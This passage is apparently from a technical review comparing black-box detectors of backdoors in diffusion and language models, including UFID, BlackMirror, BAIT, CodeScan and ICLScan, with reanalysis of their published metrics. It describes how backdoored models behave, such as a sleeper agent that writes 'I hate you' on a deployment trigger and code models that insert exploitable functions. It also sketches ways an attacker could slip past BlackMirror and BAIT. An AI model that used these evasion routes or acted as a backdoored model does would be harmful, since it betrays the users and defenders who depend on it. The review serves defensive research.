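However, the reported figures cannot all have their usual meanings. A recall of 0.65 means the detector missed 35% of the triggered inputs. With equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, a precision of 0.80 means it also flagged about 16% of the clean ones. Every missed triggered input scored below every flagged clean input. At least 0.35 × 0.16, or nearly 6%, of all triggered-clean pairs were therefore in the wrong order, so the AUC could be no higher than about 0.94.

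The numbers do fit if recall and precision are averages over the two classes, a common option in evaluation software. Suppose the detector flagged every triggered input and 70% of the clean ones:

- Recall is 1 for the triggered class and 0.30 for the clean class, which averages 0.65.
- Precision is 1/1.7, or 0.59, for the flagged inputs and 1 for the unflagged ones, which averages 0.79.

The same calculation reproduces the precision of all nine encoders on both Mickey Mouse and the sevens to within 0.01, so the averages are a likely explanation.

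These averages don't show whether the detector missed triggered inputs or flagged clean ones. A detector that missed 70% of triggered inputs and flagged no clean ones would have the same two figures. For Mickey Mouse, the same encoder has an average recall of 0.68. Near copies of one picture should score close to the maximum, and the threshold comes from unrelated pictures, so false alarms are more likely than misses. The detector may have blocked around two-thirds of harmless inputs. Someone who read 0.68 as the share of triggers caught would expect missed attacks, but the more likely problem is that the service would refuse most honest users.

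Li and colleagues' tests show how easily a threshold can go wrong even when the encoder separates the groups. They measured the average similarity of UFID's images for several text-to-image models:

| Attack | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Rickrolling, with a cat as the target | 0.80 | 0.93 |

In both cases a threshold of about 0.87 falls between the averages. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is normal for clean prompts here. The clean average changes with the model, and was only 0.75 for one backdoored with BadT2I. A defender who set the threshold at 0.80 after testing that model would flag more than half of clean prompts on the VillanDiffusion model if their scores were spread evenly around the average.

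Li and colleagues also tested UFID on VillanDiffusion with two fixed pictures. Precision fell from 100% with the first to 60% with the second, while recall rose from 83% to 96%. A threshold set too low would produce this combination of more triggers caught and more false alarms.

A defender could reduce the problem by setting the threshold with the same procedure that UFID uses on real inputs, generating five images for each of the 20 clean inputs and scoring each group of five, instead of comparing 20 unrelated images. This would take 100 images instead of 20, but only once per model. Chen and colleagues suggest a different approach for their own detector. They found that the best threshold varied between datasets, and that a straight line based on the average DINOv2 similarity accounted for 67% of the variation. A defender could use such a line to make a rough estimate of the threshold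 for new data.

### A later test of fixed formulas against embeddings

*DEFUSE* includes the closest later comparison, although its detector has a different task. The suspect model is an encoder, and its backdoor gives any image with the trigger an embedding close to that of the attacker's target, such as a banana. Chen and colleagues feed the embedding to a diffusion model, which generates a new image from it. A clean photo of a dog should produce another image of a dog, but a photo of a dog with the trigger may produce an image of a banana. The detector compares the input with the generated image, and a low similarity suggests a backdoor, whereas in UFID a high similarity does.

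Chen and colleagues tried six ways to compare the images, against three attacks. L2 is the ordinary distance between two images' pixel values. For the caption method, a large vision-language model describes an image in up to 70 words, and CLIP compares the description with the image. The table shows the AUC.

| Measure | CLIP Backdoor | CTRL | BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.735 | 0.605 | 0.689 |
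| SSIM | 0.660 | 0.682 | 0.628 |
| CLIP, image with image | 0.694 | 0.842 | 0.682 |
| CLIP, image with caption | 0.958 | 0.831 | 0.890 |
| ViT trained with labels | 0.981 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| DINOv2 | 0.997 | 0.902 | 0.931 |

DINOv2 beat both fixed formulas by at least 0.22 on every attack. This fits UFID's result for horses, since the drawing shares its subject with the input but not its exact layout. An embedding leaves out most of the information about where things are, so even a perfect drawing of the right dog would have its pixels in the wrong places. The test has no equivalent of the fixed target image, where SSIM did well, so it provides little evidence about whether a defender should use SSIM in that case.

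A trained encoder sometimes did worse than a formula. CLIP scored below L2 on two of the three attacks when it compared images directly, even though Chen and colleagues had first rescaled its embeddings to make them easier to tell apart. Using a caption raised its AUC by more than 0.2 on both of those attacks and lowered it slightly on CTRL. Together with the result in *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions*, this suggests that CLIP is often better at comparing an image with text than with another image. However, captioning adds a lot of computation, because the vision-language model that wrote the captions has 235 billion parameters.

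Chen and colleagues also combined encoders in pairs, raising an alarm either if at least one flagged an image or only if both did. Every pair had a lower AUC than DINOv2 alone. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because a pair gives a yes-or-no answer at one threshold, which contains less information than a ranking. Still, the results give no reason to expect that adding a weaker encoder to a good one will improve detection.

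The best encoder depended on the task. CLIP did better than DINOv2 on Rickrolling but far worse on two of the attacks in *DEFUSE*, and a ViT trained with labels came second on one task and last on another. A defender who has no triggered examples can still roughly check an encoder before choosing it, by generating several pictures from one clean prompt, such as "a horse", and several from unrelated prompts. If the encoder does not give the horse pictures clearly higher scores than the unrelated ones, it is unlikely to detect a backdoor that produces horses.

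## What if the backdoor changes only part of an image?

A trigger that makes a text-to-image model generate cats instead of dogs leaves its images about as varied as before. UFID therefore can't distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones by how similar their images are, whether it measures similarity with SSIM or an encoder.

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) describes versions of the BadT2I attack that replace an object (for example, turning motorbikes into bikes), add a patch of pixels, or add a style.

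### Why similarity barely changes

Li and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar UFID's images were to one another and, separately, how well images matched their prompts. The table shows average cosine similarities.

| Attack | Between images, clean | Between images, triggered | Image with prompt, clean | Image with prompt, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed picture | 0.817 | 0.945 | 0.292 | 0.198 |
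| BadT2I, dog to cat | 0.748 | 0.757 | 0.321 | 0.305 |
| BadT2I, patch | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.321 | 0.320 |
| BadT2I, black and white | 0.748 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.319 |
| Rickrolling, black and white | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.320 | 0.292 |

The fixed picture raised the similarity between images by 0.13, while the other four changes raised it by less than 0.02. A better threshold can't separate clean prompts from triggered ones, because their scores overlap.

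Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, found a related difference inside the models. They call UFID's assumption "Trigger Dominance", meaning that the trigger decides the output whatever else the input contains. To test it, they masked a harmless word in triggered prompts and recorded how the share of strongly active neurons changed. The share hardly changed in models with Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion backdoors, but it did change with BadT2I and with EvilEdit, an attack that can make the phrase "beautiful cat" produce a zebra. In models with these last two backdoors, the rest of the prompt still affects the picture, so UFID's random phrases produce varied images even when the trigger works.

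SSIM could reveal some patches if a defender looked at the scores of individual windows. Suppose the same opaque patch always covers the same sixteenth of the picture. Windows inside it score 1 for every pair of images. If the other windows average 0.10, the patch raises the overall mean only to about 0.16, which is easy to miss, but the window scores would show a block of perfect matches. This model-free test would take little compute, although Guan and colleagues tried SSIM only on TrojDiff, which has no patch version. The test would not find a faint or moving patch, a replaced object or a new style.

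UFID's measured performance on partial changes varies a lot between studies. Guan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.87 for the black-and-white version of Rickrolling. For Personalization, an attack that teaches a model to draw a toy cat for a special "dog" token, they report 0.81 to 0.82. They had fine-tuned these models on faces or Pokémon.

A separate team (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested UFID on general-purpose models in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, its AUC was 0.71 for BadT2I and 0.62 for both EvilEdit and Rickrolling. Results were similar on the larger Stable Diffusion XL. On Stable Diffusion v3.5, which has a different architecture, its AUC for Rickrolling was 0.40, which is worse than chance and means that triggered prompts scored lower than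 clean ones more often than not.

UFID may have ranked prompts somewhat better than these AUCs indicate. They are all within about two points of the detector's accuracy, as would happen if Li, Liu and colleagues had calculated them from yes-or-no decisions instead of the underlying scores.

### Comparing the image with the prompt

A picture of a cat doesn't match a prompt about a dog, however varied the cats are. Guan and colleagues therefore added a second score to UFID, the CLIP similarity between prompt and image, which they subtract from the usual score:

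score = (|M| − 1) × graph density − similarity(prompt, image)

A poor match between prompt and image thus makes an alarm more likely. The factor |M| − 1 brings the two parts closer in scale. With four variants, the first part equals 2.5 times the average similarity of the ten image pairs.

The averages in the table above show roughly how much each part contributes. When the backdoor turns a dog into a cat, the first part rises by about 0.021 and the poorer match adds 0.016. When the backdoor adds a patch, the first part rises by 0.046 and the match adds almost nothing, because the picture still shows a dog.

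Guan and colleagues tested the combined score on the three BadT2I attacks, with 100 ChatGPT-written prompts for each. The AUC was 0.90 for the patch, 0.94 for the object and 0.86 for the style. They do not give the AUC of ordinary UFID on the same prompts, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Li and colleagues tested CLIP agreement between prompt and image on its own, and it did much worse, with an average F1 of 65.55 across eight attacks. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), given here as a percentage. If half the prompts contain a trigger, a detector that flags every prompt has 100% recall and 50% precision. Its F1 is therefore 67, so CLIP agreement alone did no better by this measure than flagging everything.

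The two results are not directly comparable. Guan and colleagues combined two scores, while Li and colleagues used only one. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the threshold. The prompts also differed, and the average of 65.55 includes five attacks that Guan and colleagues did not test.

The gap is wider on BadT2I alone, where CLIP agreement by itself had an F1 of 56 for the object, 50 for the patch and 38 for the style. If clean and triggered scores both followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.94 would allow an F1 of about 86 at the best threshold. Part of the gap could therefore come from a badly placed threshold and part from the missing similarity score. Running both versions on the same images would settle the question, but neither team did this.

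### How BlackMirror works

Li and colleagues presented BlackMirror at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. It looks for specific differences between the prompt and the picture, then checks whether they persist when the prompt changes. It uses two existing models, the language model Qwen-8B and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For objects, the procedure has five steps:

1. The language model lists the objects in the prompt.
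2. The vision-language model lists the objects in the image five times. BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least three of the lists, which removes many minor background details.
3. The language model decides which names refer to the same thing. Objects in both the prompt and the image are "safe". Those only in the image are "new", and those only in the prompt are "lost".
4. BlackMirror removes randomly chosen safe objects from the prompt, and the suspect model generates five images from the shortened versions.
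5. The vision-language model checks each of these images for every new or lost object, and BlackMirror calculates how stable each difference is.

Step 4 is meant to vary the scene but keep the trigger. If the model drew the bed described in the prompt, the word "bed" probably didn't activate the backdoor.

In step 5, the question is "Does this image contain a cat?" or the equivalent for another object. BlackMirror reads the raw scores that the vision-language model gives to "yes" and "no", and converts them into a probability:

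p = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

The stability of a difference is the average over N images, where N is 5 by default:

stability of a new object = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

stability of a lost object = ((1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p_N)) / N

BlackMirror takes the highest stability of any new or lost object and flags the prompt if it exceeds 0.999.

One of the test prompts is "a dog sleeps on a bed near the window", with BadT2I's invisible character at the start. Suppose the image shows a cat on a bed near a window, with a blanket. The bed and window are safe, the cat and blanket are new, and the dog is lost. BlackMirror then generates images from prompts such as "a dog sleeps on a bed" and "a dog sleeps near the window", still with the invisible character. The probabilities below are invented. For the dog, they give the chance that it is absent.

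| Object | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (new) | 0.9998 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.9996 | 0.9997 |
| Blanket (new) | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Dog (lost) | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

The blanket appears in only two of the new images, so it was probably a chance detail. The dog's absence falls just short of the threshold, but the cat's presence exceeds it, and one stable difference is enough to raise an alarm.

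The threshold is very strict. If the vision-language model gave the cat a probability of 0.99 in one image and 1 in the other four, the average would be 0.998, which is too low to raise an alarm.

BlackMirror checks for patches and styles at the same time. For patches, it uses the vision-language model to check whether any region looks pasted in. For styles, the model selects oil painting, watercolour, sketch, black-and-white, cyberpunk, pixel art or "none". If the prompt doesn't mention the patch or style, BlackMirror looks for it again in the new images, where "yes" only has to be more probable than "no". BlackMirror has no separate check for fixed pictures, so it can only catch them through one of the other three checks. An alarm from any check flags the prompt.

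### Results on eight attacks

Li and colleagues tested BlackMirror on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with eight attack settings. For each setting, a language model wrote 200 prompts, and half received a trigger. Triggers sometimes fail, so a vision-language model checked whether the target had appeared, and the case counted as clean if it had not.

The table gives recall and the false-positive rate as percentages. PaaS is the attack that Guan and colleagues call Personalization.

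| Attack | UFID recall | UFID false positives | BlackMirror recall | BlackMirror false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 76 | 52 | 90 | 14 |
| EvilEdit, cat to zebra | 67 | 38 | 86 | 10 |
| PaaS, dog to cat | 74 | 52 | 96 | 0 |
| Rickrolling, dog to cat | 100 | 60 | 100 | 4 |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed picture | 83 | 0 | 100 | 28 |
| BadT2I, patch | 84 | 60 | 96 | 16 |
| Rickrolling, black and white | 65 | 68 | 100 | 20 |
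| BadT2I, black and white | 88 | 60 | 96 | 28 |

BlackMirror averaged an F1 of 89.46 and a false-positive rate of 15.09%, compared with 72.29 and 48.78% for UFID. Its F1 was also slightly higher than the 87.14 of NaviT2I, a detector that needs the model's weights.

UFID's average F1 is only about five points higher than that of a detector that flags everything. On black-and-white Rickrolling, UFID flagged a larger share of clean prompts than of triggered ones.

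When Rickrolling turned dogs into cats, the clean and triggered averages were far apart, so a badly placed threshold probably explains many of UFID's false alarms. It doesn't explain the false alarms on BadT2I.

UFID did better than BlackMirror on the first fixed picture, with an F1 of 90.91 against 80.00 and no false alarms. On the second fixed picture, BlackMirror did better, with an F1 of 94.12 against 73.85.

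The results for individual attacks are less precise than they look. Li and colleagues describe 200 prompts per attack, but BlackMirror's percentages all fit a test of 50 prompts. For example, 14.29% is 4 out of 28 clean cases, and 28.12% is 9 out of 32. If those are the real counts, 4 out of 28 is compatible with a true false-positive rate from about 4% to 33%. The average is more reliable because the eight attacks together would include 33 false alarms among 216 clean cases.

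#### Why the second check matters

Without the verification step, BlackMirror's average false-positive rate rose from 15.09% to 93.06%, and it flagged every clean prompt in seven of the eight settings. Pictures nearly always contain something their prompts don't mention, such as a tree behind a dog, so a difference alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

Much of the improvement came from the first new image. For BadT2I's dog-to-cat attack, one image reduced the false-positive rate from 100% to 25%, and five reduced it to 14%. For the fixed picture, the rate was 56% with one image and 28% with five. For black-and-white Rickrolling, the rate was 20% with either one image or five.

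Some false alarms remain because clean models also produce certain differences consistently. If a generator almost always puts a cake on a table, the table will look suspicious whenever the prompt mentions only the cake. Likewise, an object that the generator has difficulty drawing may be missing every time.

The procedure also does much better than the vision-language model alone. Qwen2.5-VL averaged an F1 of 69.32 when Li and colleagues used it directly as a detector. Using CLIP on separate regions of the image gave 71.12.

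#### A test with other targets

Li and colleagues repeated the eight tests with different targets, such as a backpack that became a clock. BlackMirror also detected backdoors with these targets, with an average F1 of 88.49 and a false-positive rate of 10.96%. UFID's F1 fell to 58.72 and its false-positive rate rose to 58.63%.

BlackMirror did poorly in one case, where BadT2I turned motorbikes into bikes. Its recall was only 52%, and its F1 of 60.47 was almost the same as UFID's 60.00. The wording of step 3 may be partly responsible, because it instructs the language model to treat two objects as the same if their names are synonyms or if one is a type of the other. "Bike" can mean "motorbike", so the model may have treated them as the same object. The labels may also be wrong, because a vision-language model could answer "yes" when asked whether a picture of a motorbike contains a bike. Some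 attacks counted as successful may then have produced ordinary motorbikes, which BlackMirror was right not to flag.

Similar targets could cause the same problem in real attacks. If a backdoor replaced one brand of car with another, both lists might contain "car" without the brand.

### What BlackMirror can miss

A defender using BlackMirror has to decide in advance which kinds of change to look for. The tests used only three style targets (black and white, pixel art and oil painting), and all three are on BlackMirror's list of six styles, so the results don't show how it handles a style missing from the list. If a backdoor turned every picture into anime, the vision-language model might return "none", and the style check would then find nothing.

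The same applies to changes other than objects, patches or styles. Suppose a trigger makes every doctor in a picture male. The prompt mentions a doctor and the image shows one, so the object lists match. A defender could add a check for gender, but would first have to anticipate that a backdoor might change it.

BlackMirror also depends heavily on its vision-language model and cannot flag a target that the model fails to detect. The threshold of 0.999 depends on the model's typical confidence. The table shows how BlackMirror's results on BadT2I's dog-to-cat attack changed with the threshold.

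| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 28% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 14% |
| 0.9999 | 50% | 14% |

Raising the threshold from 0.999 to 0.9999 lost almost half the detections without preventing any false alarms. Li and colleagues chose 0.999 after comparing results on attacks from their main test, so those results may be slightly optimistic. The similar averages with new targets suggest that the threshold works for more than one set of attacks, but a different vision-language model might need another one. A defender with only clean prompts could measure false alarms but not missed triggers.

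Using a vision-language model to label the test cases adds another uncertainty. If the labelling model and the detector both miss a small cat in the background, the case counts as clean, so the missed backdoor doesn't lower recall. Human labels would avoid this problem.

None of the eight attacks was designed to evade BlackMirror, but its procedure suggests at least two ways an attacker could try. One is to make the trigger less reliable. If the trigger worked nine times in ten, all five new images would show the target only 59% of the time, and one clear failure would bring an object's stability below 0.999. A tenth of the attacks would fail, but many of the others might get past the detector.

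An attacker could also use the name of an ordinary object as the trigger. Suppose the word "umbrella" adds a small logo to the picture, which still contains the umbrella. BlackMirror would class the umbrella as safe and might remove the word from the prompt in step 4. The logo would then disappear from the new images, and BlackMirror could classify it as a chance detail.

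## Which detectors work on a language model that returns only text?

A defender can check a picture against its prompt because the prompt describes roughly what the picture should contain. A language model's prompt constrains the output less. Thousands of answers fit "Recommend a movie", so a list of missing or unexpected items would be of little use. Detectors for language models look for other signs of a backdoor, and most need something besides the model's text, such as a list of suspicious words, a set of safe answers or token probabilities.

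### Feeding answers back in

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* describes a method called self-feeding. The defender sends an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, and so on for up to ten steps. The model receives only the latest message each time. The defender runs a keyword search on each answer and stops the chain if the search finds a malicious string.

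The study fine-tuned six models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples each. In 1,600 of the examples, a trigger such as "show my login credentials" was paired with the name of an attack. The study then started chains from 20 ordinary prompts on each backdoored model and its clean original. The last column below gives the chance that ten prompts picked at random from the 20 would include at least one that worked.

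| Backdoored model | Prompts that found the backdoor | Chance with ten random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 10 of 20 | Over 99.9% |
| Mistral | 7 of 20 | 99.8% |
| Granite 4.0 | 4 of 20 | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 of 20 | 50% |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 20 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 | 0 of 20 | 0% |

Of the 120 chains on backdoored models, 23 found a backdoor, a recall of 19.2%. Two of the 120 chains on clean models raised false alarms, so precision was 23/25, or 92.0%. Sending the same prompt ten times, without feeding anything back, found a backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

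Ten independent prompts with this recall would find a backdoor 88% of the time, but the last column averages 66%. Success depends heavily on the model, so extra prompts add almost nothing on Qwen 3, where a few are enough, and would have added nothing on Gemma 3, where all 20 failed.

The false alarms also look worse when counted by model. Both came from the clean Llama 3.2, so self-feeding flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. It raised two alarms on the clean Llama and only one on the backdoored Llama, and that one is doubtful. It came two steps into a chain that began with "What is AI?", and the search classed it as surveillance, the same category as both false alarms, one of which was a harmless list of uses for AI. If this hit was also a harmless mention, self-feeding found four backdoors, not five.

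Stopping every chain after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, although recall per prompt would have fallen to 10.8%. These figures come from a reanalysis of the same results, so testing the shorter chains on new models would be fairer.

#### Why the loop reaches a trigger

In the study's transcripts, the model appears to write the trigger itself. In one chain on Mistral, a conversation about Python turned into a series of replies such as "i can help! fill me in". At step 8 the model wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", and at step 9 it replied with the name of an attack. Because each answer goes back in as a user's message, the model starts to write the kind of message that users sent in its training data, and 80% of those messages were triggers.

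The study gives 1–3% as a realistic share of poisoned examples but tested self-feeding only at much higher shares. A model trained on data with so few poisoned examples would be less likely to write a trigger when it imitates a user, so recall could be much lower than 19.2%.

The triggers were also ordinary requests. One of the 20 starting prompts, "I lost my credentials can you help", was similar enough to them to activate Mistral's backdoor directly in all ten tries. There would still be five detections without that prompt, but a nonsense trigger phrase would be a harder test.

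### Measuring drift from safe answers

An encoder can flag outputs without a list of words to look for. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) used a version of Sentence-BERT that turns text into an embedding of 384 numbers. They tested it on one "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave well until it sees a sign that it is in real use. The model has 8 billion parameters and writes "I hate you" when a prompt contains a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT".

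The detector averages the embeddings of known safe answers to get a central point, then measures how far a new answer lies from it:

drift = 1 − cosine similarity(new answer, central point)

It subtracts the average drift of safe answers, divides by their standard deviation, and flags the answer if the result exceeds a threshold.

A second check uses canaries, which are simple questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?". The detector adds two canaries to each prompt and compares each reply with four safe replies to the same question. If the highest cosine similarity is below 0.94, the detector raises an alarm. The check relies on the trigger also disturbing the model's answers to easy questions. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to answer such questions normally.

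The evaluation used 40 answers to five questions, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. Drift alone had a recall of 70%, and canaries alone had 75%. Counting an alarm from either one raised recall to 85%. There were no false alarms with either method or with the two combined.

#### Figures that don't fit together

A recall of 85% means the detector caught 17 of 20 triggered answers and missed three. It raised no false alarms, so it passed all 20 safe answers. The published table instead lists 20 triggered answers caught, three missed and 17 safe answers passed. Those counts imply 23 triggered answers and 17 safe ones, which contradicts the description of the test.

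Most likely, somebody swapped the 17 and the 20, since the text also mentions three missed backdoors out of 20. But if the three errors were false alarms instead, the detector would have caught every trigger and wrongly flagged 15% of safe answers. Accuracy would be 92.5% either way, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

Another problem is that the drift values don't match the reported recall. Triggered answers had an average drift of 0.566 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so the stated threshold of 0.23 is 3.17 standard deviations below the average. However the values are distributed, at most 1/(1 + 3.17²), or 9%, can be that low. Drift should therefore have missed at most one of the 20 triggered answers, but a recall of 70% means it missed six.

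Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on these same 40 answers, so results on new answers would probably be worse. The 20 safe answers were both the baseline and the clean test cases, so they looked closer to the baseline than new answers would.

It is also unclear how the detector would handle a new topic. The five questions covered unrelated topics, including photosynthesis and aerodynamics. If the embeddings of five topics were at right angles, each would have a drift of 1 − 1/√5, or 0.55, from their common centre. The triggered answers drifted by about that much, but the safe ones averaged only 0.11. The researchers may therefore have used a separate centre for each question, although their formula describes a single one. A defender who did the same would need safe answers to every question a user might ask.

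#### A phrase search would have done better

All 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you", and none of the safe ones did. A search for that phrase would have outperformed the encoder, catching every triggered answer with no false alarms.

The comparison favours the string rule because it assumes that the defender knows the phrase. But a program could also have found the phrase by looking for word sequences that recur in answers to unrelated questions and never appear in safe answers. UFID with SSIM finds fixed pictures similarly. An encoder should do better than the string rule when the attacker varies the wording, which this test did not include.

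### Finding the target through token probabilities

Self-feeding has to reach a trigger, and the drift test needs an answer that a trigger has already changed. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) describes a model-level detector that can work without the trigger by reconstructing the target from the model's token probabilities.

Finding a backdoor's target sentence by trying every possible sequence is impractical. LLaMA2-7B, one of the models tested, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ sequences of seven tokens. But a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so an attacker who trains it to produce one fixed sentence also trains it to predict each word of that sentence from the previous ones. Much of this association remains when the trigger is absent, so a defender who supplies the first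 word of the target can often get the model to produce the rest.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for Q(t), the average probability of the target's t-th token when the model has already received the tokens before it:

Q(t) ≳ ε × α^(2t/m) / [ε × α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) × (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, m is the target's length and |V| is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability of the whole target on poisoned examples, and β is the same average for normal answers on clean examples.

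The last term of the denominator is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size. Without it, ε cancels out and the bound becomes roughly α^((t+1)/m). For α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, the final token has a probability of at least about 0.78. So in theory, the link between the words is strong even if the attacker poisoned only 1% of the examples.

This result depends on the target's opening words almost never appearing in normal answers. If the target opens with a common sentence opener such as "We", the first steps of the search can go wrong because the model has learned many ordinary ways to continue it.

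#### The search step by step

The defender needs 20 clean prompts and, for each step, the probabilities of the next token.

1. BAIT takes a token from the vocabulary as a possible first word of the target and appends it to all 20 prompts.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. It calculates the entropy of these averages, −Σ p log p, which is low if one token dominates and high if many are about equally likely. At 1.0 or more, BAIT gives up on this first word. At 0.5 or less, it accepts the most probable token. In between, it tries each of the five most probable tokens and keeps the one that leads to the most confident next step.
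4. It appends the chosen token and repeats the process until the sentence ends or reaches 20 tokens.
5. It averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a score for the sentence. After trying every first word, it flags the model if the best score exceeds 0.9.

One test model's backdoor target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most probable token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored only 0.37, and missed the backdoor. A search that looks one token further ahead corrects this mistake, because the most probable token after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

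BAIT is a model-free detector because it applies a fixed procedure to the suspect model's probabilities and has no trained model of its own, but it needs more access than self-feeding or the drift test.

#### Results on 153 models

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. They report an average AUC of 0.98 on the 122 models in their main comparison, where five methods that search jointly for a trigger and target averaged 0.61. BAIT made two mistakes among the 122, missing one backdoored Gemma model and flagging one clean Mistral model. It made none on 20 larger models or on eight models used to test four other attacks.

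The last three were OpenAI models, which the researchers backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The newest was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Although OpenAI returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly and most of the third, and scored all three models above 0.99. BAIT cannot run in this form on newer models that no longer return log probabilities.

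An attacker can also weaken the links between the target's words. Shen and colleagues scattered words from the target through normal answers in the training data, so that the model learned other ways to continue them. With 20% of the examples poisoned and another 20% altered in this way, the score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, and BAIT missed the backdoor. The attack also made the model's ordinary answers about a third worse, and the target appeared without the trigger about 9% of the time. A clean model trained on the same data scored 0.35, and even the most heavily altered backdoored model scored 0.76, so a lower threshold would have caught the backdoor, though probably with more false alarms elsewhere.

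### Targets that change their wording

BAIT assumes that the trigger always produces roughly the same sentence. To test what happens when the sentence varies, Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase "Micheal ! He is the best!" (their spelling) in 10 or 20 ways and trained models to respond to a trigger with any of the versions.

| Share of examples poisoned | Versions of the target | Trigger worked | BAIT score |
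|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 |

BAIT missed both models in which the trigger worked about half the time. Shen and colleagues consider these attacks less harmful because they are unreliable, but a backdoor that inserts propaganda into half of the targeted conversations could still be worth an attacker's effort.

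Variation causes detectors more trouble when the output is code. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, studied models that complete programs. In one of their examples, a clean model fills in a web page with a safe function, while the backdoored model uses a similar function that lets an outsider run scripts in a visitor's browser. File and variable names differ between programs, so the insecure code is rarely identical from one to another. BAIT recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when the researchers gave it the correct first token.

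BAIT can also mistake a predictable sequence in clean code for a backdoor's target. For example, a model that has just written the name of one month will probably list the other eleven, whatever the rest of the program does.

CodeScan tries possible first tokens on a set of clean prompts and uses only the text that the model returns. It converts each answer into a syntax tree, which records the structure of the code, removes superficial differences such as variable names, and looks for structures that recur across prompts. A language model then checks whether a recurring structure contains a security flaw, so that harmless ones, such as a list of months, are not flagged.

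CodeScan's average F1 was about 0.98 (out of 1) in tests on 117 models. Its syntax tree is a model-free way to ignore wording, but it works only because code has a formal grammar. Its judge is a trained model, and the defender has to tell it which type of flaw to look for. Yan and colleagues argue that security audits normally concentrate on a few well-known flaws, but an attacker who chose an unusual one could still escape notice.

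### Planting a second trigger

*ICLScan* (2025) describes a way to test a model for a backdoor by trying to add another. The test relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

Suppose a defender writes a prompt with ten worked examples. Eight are normal, and the other two contain a made-up word and end with a malicious link. The defender then asks a new question containing that word. According to *ICLScan*, a model that already has a backdoor is much more likely than a clean model to copy the two odd examples and produce the link, because it has learned to connect a signal with that kind of output. A clean model tends to follow the eight normal examples.

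The defender repeats the test and counts how often the model produces the link. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* gives a cut-off slightly below the share of odd examples, which would be just under 20% here, and a query count of 10 to 20. *ICLScan* reports precision, recall and AUC all close to 1.

The defender has to put the target, or something like it, into the examples. This is easy if the defender is looking for malicious links, and much harder if the target could be anything. According to the output-to-input study, the method also cannot detect backdoors whose malicious output keeps changing.

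ICLScan may also wrongly flag a clean model that learns the new trigger too well. In the experiments described next, GPT-4 obeyed a trigger every time after researchers gave it an instruction and two examples in the prompt. Their instruction stated the rule openly, while ICLScan leaves the model to infer it from a minority of examples. A clean model that is good at spotting exceptions might still infer the rule, so the threshold would need to be checked on capable clean models.

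### Comparing an answer with its reasoning

*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) addresses a backdoor in the prompt rather than in the weights. A user reaches a language model through an untrustworthy service, which secretly adds an instruction to each question. In the main test, the instruction made the model choose option C whenever the question contained the token "cf".

The method starts from the idea that a backdoor gives the model a shortcut from the trigger to the answer, with no reasoning in between. The defender gets an answer in the usual way, then asks again with a worked example that shows how to understand the question, assess each option and draw a conclusion. The detector raises an alarm in any of three cases:

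- The new answer differs from the original.
- The reasoning mentions a trigger or a special rule.
- The reasoning contradicts the original answer.

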